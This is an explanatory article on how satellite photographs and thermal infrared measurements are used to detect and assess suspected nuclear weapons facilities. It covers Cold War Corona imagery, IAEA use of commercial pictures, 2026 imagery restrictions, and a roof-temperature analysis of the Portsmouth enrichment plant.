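# Satellite and thermal infrared observation of suspected weapons facilities

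## What satellites can see at a weapons site

Analysts use satellite pictures and heat measurements to judge whether a plant that could make nuclear weapons material exists, what it is for and whether it is running. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this around 1960 with secret film cameras. Since about 2000, private companies have sold images sharp enough for the same work, and academics and hobbyists now do some of it too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has had its own imagery unit since 2001. The agency's hardest problem is the undeclared facility, a site that a state has not reported although an agreement requires it to. Inspectors cannot visit a site they do not know about, but satellites can pass over any country without its permission. Governments may one day face a similar problem with data centers, if they agree to limits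 on AI and want to check that others comply.

Analysts look for observable traces, such as a plume of vapor or a warm roof, that point to a particular activity. These traces are called signatures, and at a nuclear site they depend on the process inside the buildings.

### Two routes to bomb material

The core of a nuclear weapon is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making that material is the hardest stage of a weapons program and, short of a test explosion, the most visible, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment for Congress. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would take, and 8 kg of plutonium metal would fit in a half-liter bottle. Satellites can photograph the industrial facilities needed to make the material,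 but they cannot track quantities this small.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then move the used fuel to another plant, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. A reactor producing 30 megawatts of heat (30 MWt) can make enough plutonium for at least one weapon a year. A commercial power reactor typically produces about a hundred times as much heat.

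The uranium route uses an enrichment plant instead of a reactor. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent uranium-235 or more, though weapon designers prefer more than 80 percent. In an older gaseous diffusion plant, compressors force a uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly, because each pass separates very little. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages and drew some 2,260 MWe at full capacity, more than two large power reactors supply. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium in fast-spinning cylinders and uses far less power.

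### What each plant needs outdoors

A reactor must discard its waste heat through cooling towers, a pond, or water drawn from a river or the sea, all of which are hard to miss. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000), a study of how to police a proposed ban on making bomb material, estimates that a pond cooling a 1,000 MWt reactor covers two to eight square kilometers. In declassified American spy photographs of Soviet and Chinese plants, Zhang also identified a tall, narrow stack for venting radioactive gas from failed fuel, a railway for heavy equipment, and a security fence. A site with a large cooling system but no high-voltage lines and no store of coal, gas or oil is probably not a commercial power station. There are exceptions even among Zhang's examples, since two plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia also supplied heat and electricity to people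 nearby.

Reprocessing plants look different. Used fuel is so radioactive that the work is done behind thick shielding in a long, narrow building called a canyon; the one at Tomsk-7 is more than 800 m long. A very high stack stands beside it, with waste ponds and rail tracks nearby. The chemical solutions are heated with steam, usually from a nearby boiler house, so smoke from its chimney can be a further clue. Traffic is another clue, since the Hanford PUREX plant in the United States received more than 1,000 rail shipments of used fuel in one year. However, these are features of superpower plants. Zhang concedes that a very small reprocessing plant would be difficult to monitor by satellite, and a plant recovering only 10 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about one bomb, would not need such a large building or so many rail shipments.

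Gaseous diffusion plants are the most conspicuous facilities. One of the three process halls at Portsmouth measures 660 by 200 m. Such a plant needs high-voltage lines, a large switchyard and often its own power station, which may also supply hot water. More than 90 percent of the electricity ends up as heat, so the plant also needs cooling towers or a river. A centrifuge plant needs almost none of this. It is small, requires no cooling towers, and may look like a warehouse or light factory from above.

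Most of these sites are fenced, isolated and served by roads, but so are many others. *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, a British and German study from the late 1990s by Jasani, Richter and colleagues, suggests looking at how heavily a site is protected. Anti-aircraft missiles usually surround a military complex, while a civil nuclear plant has only a light perimeter. This difference helps to distinguish military sites from civil ones, but does little to distinguish a nuclear site from an ammunition depot.

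### Optical, thermal and radar sensors

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, at wavelengths of about 0.4 to 1 micrometer, and produce an image much like a photograph. They need daylight and a clear sky. They show shapes, colors, vehicles, vapor plumes and shadows. In a 1969 spy photograph of the Chinese reactor site at Jiuquan, the fence and the stack were too thin to see, but their shadows were clearly visible. Shadows can also be used to measure height. On level ground, an object's height is the length of its shadow times the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 30 degrees, a stack that casts a 100 m shadow is about 58 m tall.

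Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers. They work day and night, but clouds block them. They produce a map of warmer and cooler surfaces. For observing a suspected weapons site, the temperature difference between a roof and the ground around it usually matters more than the exact temperature of either. The sensors detect heat from inside a building only after some of that heat has reached the outer surface, because they cannot see through a roof.

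Thermal images are blurrier than visible ones taken through the same telescope, because the smallest detail a telescope can separate grows with the wavelength. A wider mirror sharpens the picture, but thermal wavelengths are about 20 times longer than visible ones, so a thermal telescope in the same orbit needs a mirror about 20 times wider to match. From 600 km up, separating two points 1 m apart takes a mirror of roughly 0.4 m in visible light and more than 7 m at 10 micrometers. This is why thermal images from Landsat, the US government's long-running civilian program, have had pixels about 60 to 120 m wide. Mid-wave sensors, which work at about 3 to 5 micrometers, can produce sharper images with the same mirror. The British operator SatVu gives a pixel size of 3.5 m for its mid-wave design in *Unlocking Hidden Insights* (2025).

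Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The best commercial radar pixels are now as small as the best optical ones. Metal edges and corners return strong echoes, so a parked vehicle can stand out on radar, and a fence that vegetation hides from an optical camera can appear as a bright line. But the image does not record color or temperature, and reading it takes practice. Jasani and colleagues thought that radar might also detect warm water, because temperature alters how water reflects microwaves, but the idea had passed only one test and they called for more rigorous work.

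### Spatial resolution and revisit interval

Spatial resolution is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. The table applies it to three objects: a truck 10 m long and 2.5 m wide, a cooling tower 25 m across at the top (Zhang measured towers of 20 to 30 m), and a 100 by 30 m building.

| Pixel width | Truck | Cooling tower | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 33 by 8 pixels; clearly a truck | 83 pixels across; rim and opening visible | 333 by 100 pixels; roof vents and loading doors visible |
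| 3 m | 3 pixels by 1; a short streak | 8 pixels across; a clear disc | 33 by 10 pixels; outline and wings visible |
| 10 m | a quarter of one pixel; usually lost | 2 or 3 pixels across; a blob | 10 by 3 pixels; a plain bar |
| 100 m | 0.25 percent of one pixel | 5 percent of one pixel | 30 percent of one pixel |

These counts slightly overstate what the sensor can resolve. Jasani and colleagues point out that two objects must be about two pixels apart to appear clearly separate, so a 10 m image resolves detail of about 20 m. Pabian (2015) reports in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* that 0.3 m images let an analyst tell a sedan from a station wagon.

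An object smaller than a pixel can still show up in a thermal image if it is hot enough, because the pixel records an average over the ground it covers. If the top of a cooling tower is 20°C warmer than the ground and fills 5 percent of a 100 m pixel, it raises the average by about 1°C, which is close to the smallest difference that older Landsat sensors could register. The analyst would learn that something in that square is warm, but not what shape it is.

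The revisit interval is the time between two chances to image the same place. If cloud covers a site two days out of three, a daily optical pass yields one usable image every three days on average. A single Landsat satellite returns every 16 days, but a fleet can image a site much more often. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification and Monitoring* (Moric, 2022) counted 300 optical and radar systems with pixels of 5 m or better in September 2021 and simulated them as one constellation. Together they could have imaged suspected missile fields in China every few hours, though this is a best case because no single customer controls all 300.

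How often a site needs to be photographed depends on the activity. Fuel has to stay in a reactor for at least several weeks to produce a useful amount of plutonium, and a gaseous diffusion plant making bomb-grade uranium takes two or three months to reach steady production, so Zhang considered a picture every few days sufficient for both. Tracking vehicles can require much shorter intervals. In spring 2014, two satellites from different companies photographed North Korea's nuclear test site 59 minutes apart. The first image showed four vehicles at one tunnel entrance. In the second, those were gone and two dark vehicles were at another entrance a kilometer away. Pabian read the change as an official visit to both tunnels, which neither image would have shown on its own.

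### Four questions about a site

Satellite images give the strongest evidence about whether a building exists, followed by what it is for, whether it is running and, last, how much it produces.

Satellite images can show with near certainty that a facility exists, provided it is above ground and analysts know where to look. A building large enough to hold an industrial process is visible at a resolution of 3 m or better, and archived images show when it was built.

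Analysts must infer a facility's purpose from what satellite images show. In late 2014 Iranian media reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organization had visited a nuclear waste store under construction near the town of Anarak. Pabian searched the area on Google Earth and found a fenced-off site with a newly paved road and a building of 75 by 25 m, where work had begun by October 2011. The building was clearly visible, but he labeled it only a "possible" waste store, the middle level of a scale that runs from "suspect" through "possible" to "probable". Some facilities are easier to identify. Coal and nuclear power stations share generator halls, switchyards and cooling systems, but only the coal plant has black heaps of fuel and conveyors leading to a boiler. Weapons plants seldom have such distinctive features, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that resembled the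 start of a reactor turned out to belong to a hotel. Zhang is optimistic about satellite imagery but holds that it "cannot make the final determination" about what a facility does. In his scheme, inspectors use it to decide where to go.

It is harder still to tell whether a plant is running, because the evidence is indirect and lasts only as long as the activity does. Reactors are the easiest to judge. SatVu published a thermal image of Pakistan's Khushab site from 3 December 2023 in which two of the reactors glow strongly, and concluded that both were active. That is plausible, but SatVu was advertising its sensor, and the image shows only one moment. A cold reactor in the same image could have been shut down or only paused, since most plutonium reactors have to stop periodically for refueling. Only a series of images can distinguish the two. Even a series may not be enough for reprocessing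 plants. Zhang expected them to show no evident heat to commercial satellites, which leaves traffic and any smoke or steam as the main clues.

Plutonium output is the weakest inference because estimating it means multiplying several uncertain quantities. Zhang gives figures for two Soviet reactors. One averaged 1,200 MWt over 32 years and made about 10 tons of weapons-grade plutonium; the other averaged 1,900 MWt over 31 years and made about 14 tons. Both produced roughly 0.7 grams per megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a 30 MWt reactor running all year would make just under 8 kg, in line with the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of about one weapon a year. An analyst with only images might put the power at 20 to 40 MWt and the operating time at 200 to 300 days. The estimate would then range from 2.8 to 8.4 kg, or from about a third of a significant quantity to about a whole one.

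An enrichment plant's power consumption can at best indicate how much separation work the plant is doing. The same work can produce a large amount of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material, and the waste heat looks much alike either way, so someone has to go inside and take a sample to tell which is being made.

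## From Corona film to commercial imagery

During the Cold War, no American inspector could enter a Soviet enrichment plant to take such a sample, so the United States had to judge Soviet plants from outside. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes a massive Western intelligence effort against the Soviet nuclear program and elaborate Soviet countermeasures. Starting in 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union from high altitude, but President Eisenhower ended the flights after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. The 24 missions had covered only a small part of the country. When the flights ended, the CIA and the Air Force were already testing a replacement, a camera satellite called Corona.

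### Film from orbit

Corona could not transmit pictures, so the satellite ejected its exposed film in a capsule that came down by parachute over the Pacific. An aircraft trailing a hook caught the capsule in midair. According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the first 13 missions returned no usable pictures. The next, launched on 18 August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 missions together. Ruffner (1995), in *Corona*, a CIA collection of declassified documents, reports that interpreters found 64 Soviet airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in that mission's film. Even so, only 12 of the first 30 missions from 1960 through 1962 were productive.

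The cameras improved quickly. The first resolved about 12 m on the ground, the versions in use by 1963 about 3 m, and the last version, introduced in 1967, about 1.5 m. Film has no pixels, so the CIA defined ground resolution as the size of the smallest visible object plus the gap beside it. As a rule, two objects in a digital image must be about two pixels apart to look separate, so 1.5 m on film corresponds to a pixel of about 0.75 m. Zhang likewise treats the late Corona frames as comparable to one-meter commercial images. From 1962 the satellites carried two cameras that photographed each target from different angles, which gave interpreters a three-dimensional view.

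Corona flew until May 1972, with 145 launches in all. The CIA's page gives its total coverage as 750 million square miles in the text but 72 million in a video narration. The larger figure is more plausible because the first successful flight alone covered 1.5 million square miles and more than a hundred launches followed. Corona mostly photographed the Soviet Union and China, covering the same ground many times.

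### How interpreters read the film

An interpreter began by comparing an unknown site with a known one. For nuclear plants, the obvious models were the American reactors and reprocessing canyons at Hanford and the diffusion halls at Oak Ridge and Portsmouth. Engineers who worked there could explain what each building was for. For missile bases, interpreters used the Soviet Union's own test ranges as the model. According to an intelligence estimate of September 1961, which Ruffner reprints, interpreters using new Corona film found paired launch pads at three sites in remote forest. The pads closely resembled a launch area at the Tyuratam test range. At a fourth site, near Kostroma, interpreters saw only a clearing of the right size for two pads and listed it as a possible complex.

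Interpreters then took measurements from the film. Corona's lens had a focal length of about 61 cm, which gives a scale of roughly 1 to 260,000 from 160 km up. The 800 m reprocessing building at Tomsk-7 would have been about 3 mm long on the film, so interpreters used magnifiers and light tables. They took lengths and widths from the scale and heights from shadows. They could work out the sun's angle from the date, time and place of a frame, or do without it if they knew one object's height. On level ground, the ratio of shadow length to height is the same for every object in a frame. If a 12 m building casts an 18 m shadow, a stack with a 150 m shadow is 100 m tall. The three-dimensional view provided a separate check.

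Interpreters then arranged the pictures of a site by date. A building absent from one frame and present in the next was started between the two, so frequent coverage narrows the date. Even a single frame can help if it shows several structures of the same kind at different stages of construction. At Yur'ya, the most advanced of the three missile sites, interpreters saw eight launchers in four pairs, at various stages of construction. From the size of the complex and the state of the work, analysts put the start of construction in autumn 1959 and its completion in early 1962. They concluded that even the simpler type of complex took at least two years to build, so they could estimate how much warning they would have of the next one. Frames taken during the construction of a nuclear plant may also show thick walls and underground rooms before the roof goes on.

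Experienced interpreters could do much of this from memory, but a service that trains hundreds of people needs written guides, called interpretation keys. A selective key is a set of annotated example photographs, from which the interpreter picks the closest match. An elimination key is a fixed series of questions, and each answer rules out some types of facility. For example, in the 1971 Corona frame of Tomsk-7 that Zhang published, the main building is very long and narrow, which counts against a diffusion plant, because diffusion halls are broad. It has no large cooling system beside it, which counts against a reactor. The very tall stack, the railway and the waste ponds then point to reprocessing.

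A key is reliable only for plants similar to those used to compile it. The analysts of 1961 thought it extremely unlikely that they had missed a missile complex in any area with recent, good photographs, but they meant complexes "of present types". If a state builds a smaller plant, or puts the same process in a different kind of building, the key does not cover it. This matters more for nuclear plants than for missile bases, since the examples came from the superpowers' very large plants.

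### Estimates that proved right or wrong

According to the same 1961 document, American analysts had estimated earlier that year that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, and they believed that mobile units operated them. The summer's film showed about 50 fixed sites in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 pads. The sites came in pairs, so where the film showed one site next to a patch of cloud, analysts inferred a second beneath the cloud, which added about ten sites. After allowing for more sites in areas not yet photographed, they reached a total of about 75 sites and 300 pads in the west, some still under construction. They therefore kept their estimate of the number of working launchers, but they had been wrong about the mobile units, an easy mistake because the missiles' support equipment was on trucks.

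The film led to a much larger correction for intercontinental missiles. American officials had feared a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead, but the analysts now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Their estimate was this low partly because interpreters had looked at many suspected areas and found no missile complexes. The strength of that evidence depended on coverage, which the analysts judged to be good for about half of the Soviet railway network, along which they expected the bases to lie. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the estimate.

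Conclusions about bomb material were harder to reach. Ruffner's collection includes reports from the early 1960s on a uranium ore plant in Romania, a nuclear weapons store in Ukraine and a search for uranium mines in western China. It also includes an estimate of 26 August 1964 on the chances of an imminent Chinese nuclear explosion. New photographs had convinced the analysts that a facility at Lop Nor, in western China, was a test site that could be ready in about two months. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October, but the analysts had judged that it did not yet have enough bomb material and would probably not test before the end of the year. They were expecting a plutonium bomb, and China used highly enriched uranium from a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. American analysts knew about the plant, but the photographs had not shown them what it was producing, and they did not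 expect it to make weapons-grade uranium so soon.

### From secret archive to open market

Among Corona's successors, Gambit satellites, first launched in 1963, photographed small areas in fine detail, while the larger Hexagon satellites took over broad searches from 1971. Both returned film. The KH-11, launched in 1976, was the first American spy satellite to record digital images and send them down by radio, according to *American espionage in the Soviet Union and Russian Federation*, an encyclopedia article. This cut the delay between taking a picture and seeing it from days or weeks to almost nothing. The US government did not acknowledge until 1978 that it used satellites for intelligence.

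Civilian images were much coarser. The first Landsat, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 m, too coarse to show most buildings. France's SPOT-1 reached 10 m in 1986, and a year later the Soviet Union began selling images with details as small as 5 m. This was enough for outsiders to follow the construction of a large plant. Researchers at King's College London bought satellite pictures of North Korea for £1,500 each and compared the nuclear center at Yongbyon in 1986 and 1990. Doyle reported in *The Independent* that they found extensive building work at a "radiological laboratory" that American sources described as a hidden plutonium plant.

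Two decisions in Washington then made more detailed imagery available. In March 1994 the government agreed to let American companies launch satellites with a resolution of one meter or better. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from Corona and two related programs, mainly because environmental scientists wanted them. Anyone can now search the collection online. According to the US Geological Survey's *Declassified Satellite Imagery*, existing scans are free and new ones cost $30 a frame.

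Corona frames also helped Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, work out what commercial satellites with one-meter resolution would be able to detect, including the vapor plumes of cooling towers. The first such satellite, Ikonos, had launched on 24 September 1999. It recorded one-meter images in black and white and four-meter images in color, and its owner, Space Imaging, sold them to the public.

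### The IAEA and the North Korean waste sites

The IAEA's interest in satellite pictures grew out of a dispute over North Korea's plutonium. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, but samples taken by inspectors contradicted this. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at about 5 percent a year, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. As Jasani and colleagues describe, the samples contained three different amounts of americium, which pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea might therefore have more plutonium than it had declared, and it had to be keeping the waste from the undeclared campaigns somewhere.

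The agency suspected two sites at Yongbyon, which 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies as Building 500, next to the reprocessing plant, and an older waste site nearby. Inspectors had already visited one suspect building under military control, but they had seen only one floor and not the one below ground. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally asked for access to both sites, and North Korea refused.

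Later that month, in a closed session, the agency showed its Board of Governors satellite photographs supplied by the United States. Some showed the building under construction, with both floors visible, and later ones showed the lower floor covered with earth. The photographs were strong evidence that North Korea had hidden part of the building, but they could not show what the rooms contained. For that the agency relied on its samples, which gave it a reason to look for waste in the place the photographs had identified. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to cooperate fully, and a United Nations document records a second resolution on 18 March.

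North Korea had meanwhile announced, on 12 March, that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections. It dismissed the evidence as "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. The agency could not easily answer this, because the photographs belonged to one of North Korea's adversaries and their secrecy prevented the agency from doing its own detailed analysis. Jasani and colleagues argue that the agency could have supported its request with SPOT and Russian pictures. Those would have been harder to dismiss as an American invention, but a 10 m SPOT image could have shown little more than the outline of a building.

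A group of advisers to the Director General recommended in 1993 and 1994 that the agency consider buying commercial pictures. Blix took up the idea in April 1995, arguing that inspectors should not forgo information that anyone else could buy. He preferred to get it from several sources or from an international satellite agency. In May 1997 the Board adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access. Zhang credits the protocol with opening the way to satellite imagery. The agency set up its imagery unit four years later. It has no satellites of its own and depends largely on commercial operators.

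### Who controls the supply

Governments can restrict commercial imagery by law, by buying it up, or by asking a company that needs their business to withhold it. *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes all three in the United States. Since 1992, every American operator has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A clause in the license, known as shutter control, lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company and not a publisher, it is largely protected from challenges based on press freedom. A 2020 rule change recognized that foreign satellites could supply much of the same data and required any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

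The U.S. government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. That approach is less practical now that hundreds of satellites can take such images, but governments remain the industry's largest customers. Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, summarizes a *New York Times* investigation that found American defense and intelligence agencies supply up to 59 percent of some operators' revenue. Companies that depend this heavily on government contracts may comply with a request almost as readily as with an order.

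Wartime restrictions on commercial satellite images had become common before 2026. Planet, which photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, and Maxar, now called Vantor, limited or delayed images of Gaza after October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its own territory, because Russia might use them. In 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, and the US temporarily cut off its access to commercial images that the American government had bought and shared. The satellites kept taking pictures, but Ukraine had relied on the US government's account to get them. Vantor and other companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

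The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 led to the widest restrictions so far. On 6 March Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. At that point both Planet and Vantor said no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet began withholding its images indefinitely and told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor also restricted access but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

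The stated aim of the indefinite hold was to stop Iran from using the pictures to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that aim but told CJR that a two-week delay already achieved it. He suspected the hold had more to do with embarrassing pictures, after satellite images helped show that an American strike had probably hit a school. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite.

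An indefinite hold on images harms nuclear monitoring much more than a delay does. Analysts who receive every picture two weeks late can still build a complete sequence of a construction site or a reactor, but under an indefinite hold they get nothing after the cutoff date unless the company later opens its archive. Planet did so in July, when it restored about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). Planet had these images because its satellites routinely photograph nearly everything. If a satellite takes pictures only to order, analysts can't later obtain images of dates when nobody ordered any.

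In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described further limits that covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and listed the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program among the work they hindered. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

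Other suppliers already fill part of the gap. Airbus of France sells single high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars, and the European Copernicus program provides coarser ones for free. *Washington Post* reporters also used pictures released by Iran, which had an obvious interest in what they showed. The reporters laid them over older Planet images and recent Copernicus ones, checked that the buildings and damage matched, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. An analyst could test pictures of a nuclear plant this way, although a 10 m Copernicus image can confirm little smaller than a new building or a collapsed roof.

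Thermal images have fewer suppliers, and Landsat is one of the main free sources. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding from the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether private companies could take it over.

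## How a heated roof shows up in thermal infrared

A roof's thermal radiation depends partly on how hot the building is inside. How well an analyst can infer from it what the machines are doing depends on what happens to the heat on its way out of the building. The most detailed case is the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant in Ohio. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) compared Landsat images of the plant with the operators' records.

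### From the machines to the roof

At Portsmouth, water carried much of the compressors' heat to the cooling towers. Air also came in through filters on the ground floor, rose past the machines on the floor above and left through adjustable vents in the roof. After talking to plant officials, Bernstein assumed the temperature under the ceiling was 60°C. A published figure for the French diffusion plant at Tricastin is 80°C.

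Some of the remaining heat passes through the roof itself, which at Portsmouth was several inches of tar, paper, insulation and gravel on steel decking. The outer surface then loses heat in two ways, by warming the air that touches it and by radiating. It settles at the temperature where the heat arriving from below equals the heat leaving above:

K(Tint − Troof)/Δx = C(Troof − Tair) + εσ(Troof⁴ − Tair⁴)

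The left side is the heat conducted through each square meter of roof. K is the conductivity of the roof material, which Bernstein set at 0.5 watts per meter per degree, and Δx is the roof's thickness, 0.1 m. On the right, C describes how readily air carries heat away, about 10 watts per square meter per degree when the air is still. The last term is the radiation. Its emissivity ε, which Bernstein assumed to be 0.9, is how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the fourth powers require temperatures in kelvin.

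If the ceiling is at 60°C, the outside air at 4°C and the roof surface at 18°C, conduction brings 5 × 42 = 210 watts per square meter up to the surface. The air removes 10 × 14 = 140 watts and radiation another 66, for a total of 206. The roof gains slightly more heat than it loses, so it settles just above 18°C, about 14°C warmer than the air.

In this example, the roof surface is warmer than the outside air by about a quarter of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and this fraction changes little at other ordinary temperatures. In Bernstein's figures, the roof is 11°C warmer than the air on a 15°C day and 6°C warmer on a 35°C day, so the signature is weakest in summer. If the building were kept at only 25°C, the same roof would be about 5°C warmer than the air on a 4°C day. An ordinary heated warehouse in winter could therefore look much like a diffusion hall in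 a heat wave.

The result depends heavily on insulation. Bernstein describes his value of K as that of a fairly good insulator, but mineral wool conducts less than a tenth as much heat. With 10 cm of mineral wool in the roof, the same 60°C hall would warm the outer surface by only 1 or 2°C. Even at Portsmouth, little of the plant's heat escaped through the roofs. The three roofs covered about 37 hectares, and at 210 watts per square meter they would have let out nearly 80 MW, less than 4 percent of the power the plant drew at full capacity.

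### Sun and wind

Sunlight warms a roof whether or not anything is running beneath it. Landsat 5 passed over Portsmouth at about 9:45 in the morning. Bernstein calculated that if the sun delivered 330 watts per square meter and the roof absorbed a quarter of it, the roof in the example would rise from 18 to 23°C, but nobody had measured how much sunlight the roof absorbed. A dark roof that absorbed 80 percent would warm by about 13°C from the sun alone, nearly as much as from the machinery. The ground receives the same sunlight but conducts much of the heat downward, which a hollow building cannot do. Bernstein accepts that even an idle hall would look much warmer than its surroundings in a daytime image.

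Wind cools the roof by carrying heat away faster, which raises C in the equation. Bernstein roughly estimates that a steady wind of 6.7 m per second would lower the roof temperatures by about 15°C. A common engineering rule puts C at about 30 for that wind speed, which gives a drop of about 9°C for the sunlit roof. By either estimate, the wind removes at least half of the warmth that the analyst is looking for. Wind also cools exposed roofs more than sheltered ones, so two buildings that are equally hot inside can have different roof temperatures. Bernstein advises discarding windy images. Analysts can judge the wind from the direction and spread of the cooling towers' vapor plumes in the visible image.

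### From the roof to a number

The sensor measures incoming radiation, and a surface with low emissivity emits less than a perfect emitter at the same temperature. If an analyst treats a gravel roof at 18°C with an emissivity of 0.9 as a perfect emitter, the calculated temperature is about 11°C. Reflected radiation from the sky makes up some of the shortfall, but only a little when the sky is clear and cold. Bernstein had no emissivity measurement for the Portsmouth roofs and based his 0.9 on typical values for concrete, rock and brick. A 5 percent error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by 2 to 3°C.

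Bare metal is far worse, with an emissivity that can be 0.1 or lower. Because a metal roof loses less heat by radiation, it would be warmer than gravel in the Portsmouth example, at about 22°C, but it would look cold in a thermal image. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces night images from an aircraft test of SatVu's sensor over northwest England. In one, two buildings at the Stanlow oil refinery appear as black rectangles among the warm equipment, and in another the dark shapes around the Birkenhead docks are probably metal roofs. An analyst who assumed that a building with a dark roof was inactive could easily be wrong.

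The radiation then crosses the atmosphere, where water vapor absorbs some of it and emits more. Rosas, Houborg and McCabe point out that correcting for this requires detailed information on water vapor. Without a correction, temperatures can be wrong by several degrees. The error matters less if the analyst only compares a roof with the ground beside it, since the added radiation is nearly the same for both. Humid air still weakens the contrast. If the air lets through 80 percent of the radiation, a roof 14°C warmer than the ground appears only about 11°C warmer.

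The sensor records a single average for everything inside a pixel. Suppose a roof 30 m square is 20°C warmer than its surroundings and lies entirely within a 100 m pixel. It covers 9 percent of the pixel, so it raises the average temperature by only 1.8°C. If the same roof is centered on the corner where four pixels meet, each pixel warms by less than half a degree. An unusually dry field or a parking lot can produce a difference of that size.

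The satellite sends down each average as a whole number, which the analyst converts first to a radiance and then to a temperature. For Landsat 5, the number ranges from 0 to 255, and the radiance L (the strength of the radiation, here in milliwatts per square centimeter, per unit of solid angle and per micrometer of wavelength) is 0.1238 + 0.00561 × the pixel's number. The temperature in kelvin is then 1260.56/ln(60.776/L + 1). A perfect emitter at 4°C gives a number of about 94, and one at 18°C gives about 123, so each step is about half a degree. Bernstein estimates that, after corrections for emissivity and the atmosphere, the smallest difference Landsat 5 could reliably measure was 0.5 to 1°C.

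### What the Portsmouth images showed

Zhang and von Hippel had already used Portsmouth as an example, and Bernstein, of Sandia National Laboratories, examined it in more detail. The plant was a good test because its operators had changed how they ran it. Until 20 November 1992 it enriched uranium to about 90 percent in three halls. The gas started in building 333, which held the 640 largest stages, the ones that used the most power. It then passed through 1,100 stages in building 330 and finished in about 2,280 smaller ones in building 326. The plant then switched to making reactor fuel enriched to 4 to 5 percent and no longer needed most of building 326. By 1994, 85 to 90 percent of the stages that had been running there in 1991 were off.

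Bernstein found about 200 Landsat 5 images of the site from 1988 to 1998. He rejected those with more than 20 percent cloud, corrupted data or no preview, which left 50. He chose two of these to analyze, one from before the change and one from after it. The first was taken on 16 February 1991, a very cold morning with a breeze, and the second on 12 March 1994, when the air was milder and almost still.

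| | 16 February 1991 | 12 March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature of the scene | −7.7°C | 4.4°C |
| Building 333, above the average | 11.8°C | 21.7°C |
| Building 330, above the average | 11.6°C | 19.7°C |
| Building 326, above the average | 11.1°C | 17.7°C |

All three halls stand out clearly in both images. Wind can explain the weaker contrast in 1991. With the 1991 temperatures, still air and the same sunlight as in Bernstein's calculation, the roof equation gives a rise of about 22°C. Increasing C from 10 to about 27, a reasonable value for a moderate breeze, lowers the rise to the 11 or 12°C he measured.

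The comparison between buildings is less clear. Building 326 was 0.6°C cooler than building 333 in 1991, with a statistical error of 0.4°C, and 4.0°C cooler in 1994, with an error of 1.0°C. A shutdown should produce a change in this direction. Bernstein describes the change as about 4°C, or four standard deviations, but these figures give 3.4°C, or about three standard deviations.

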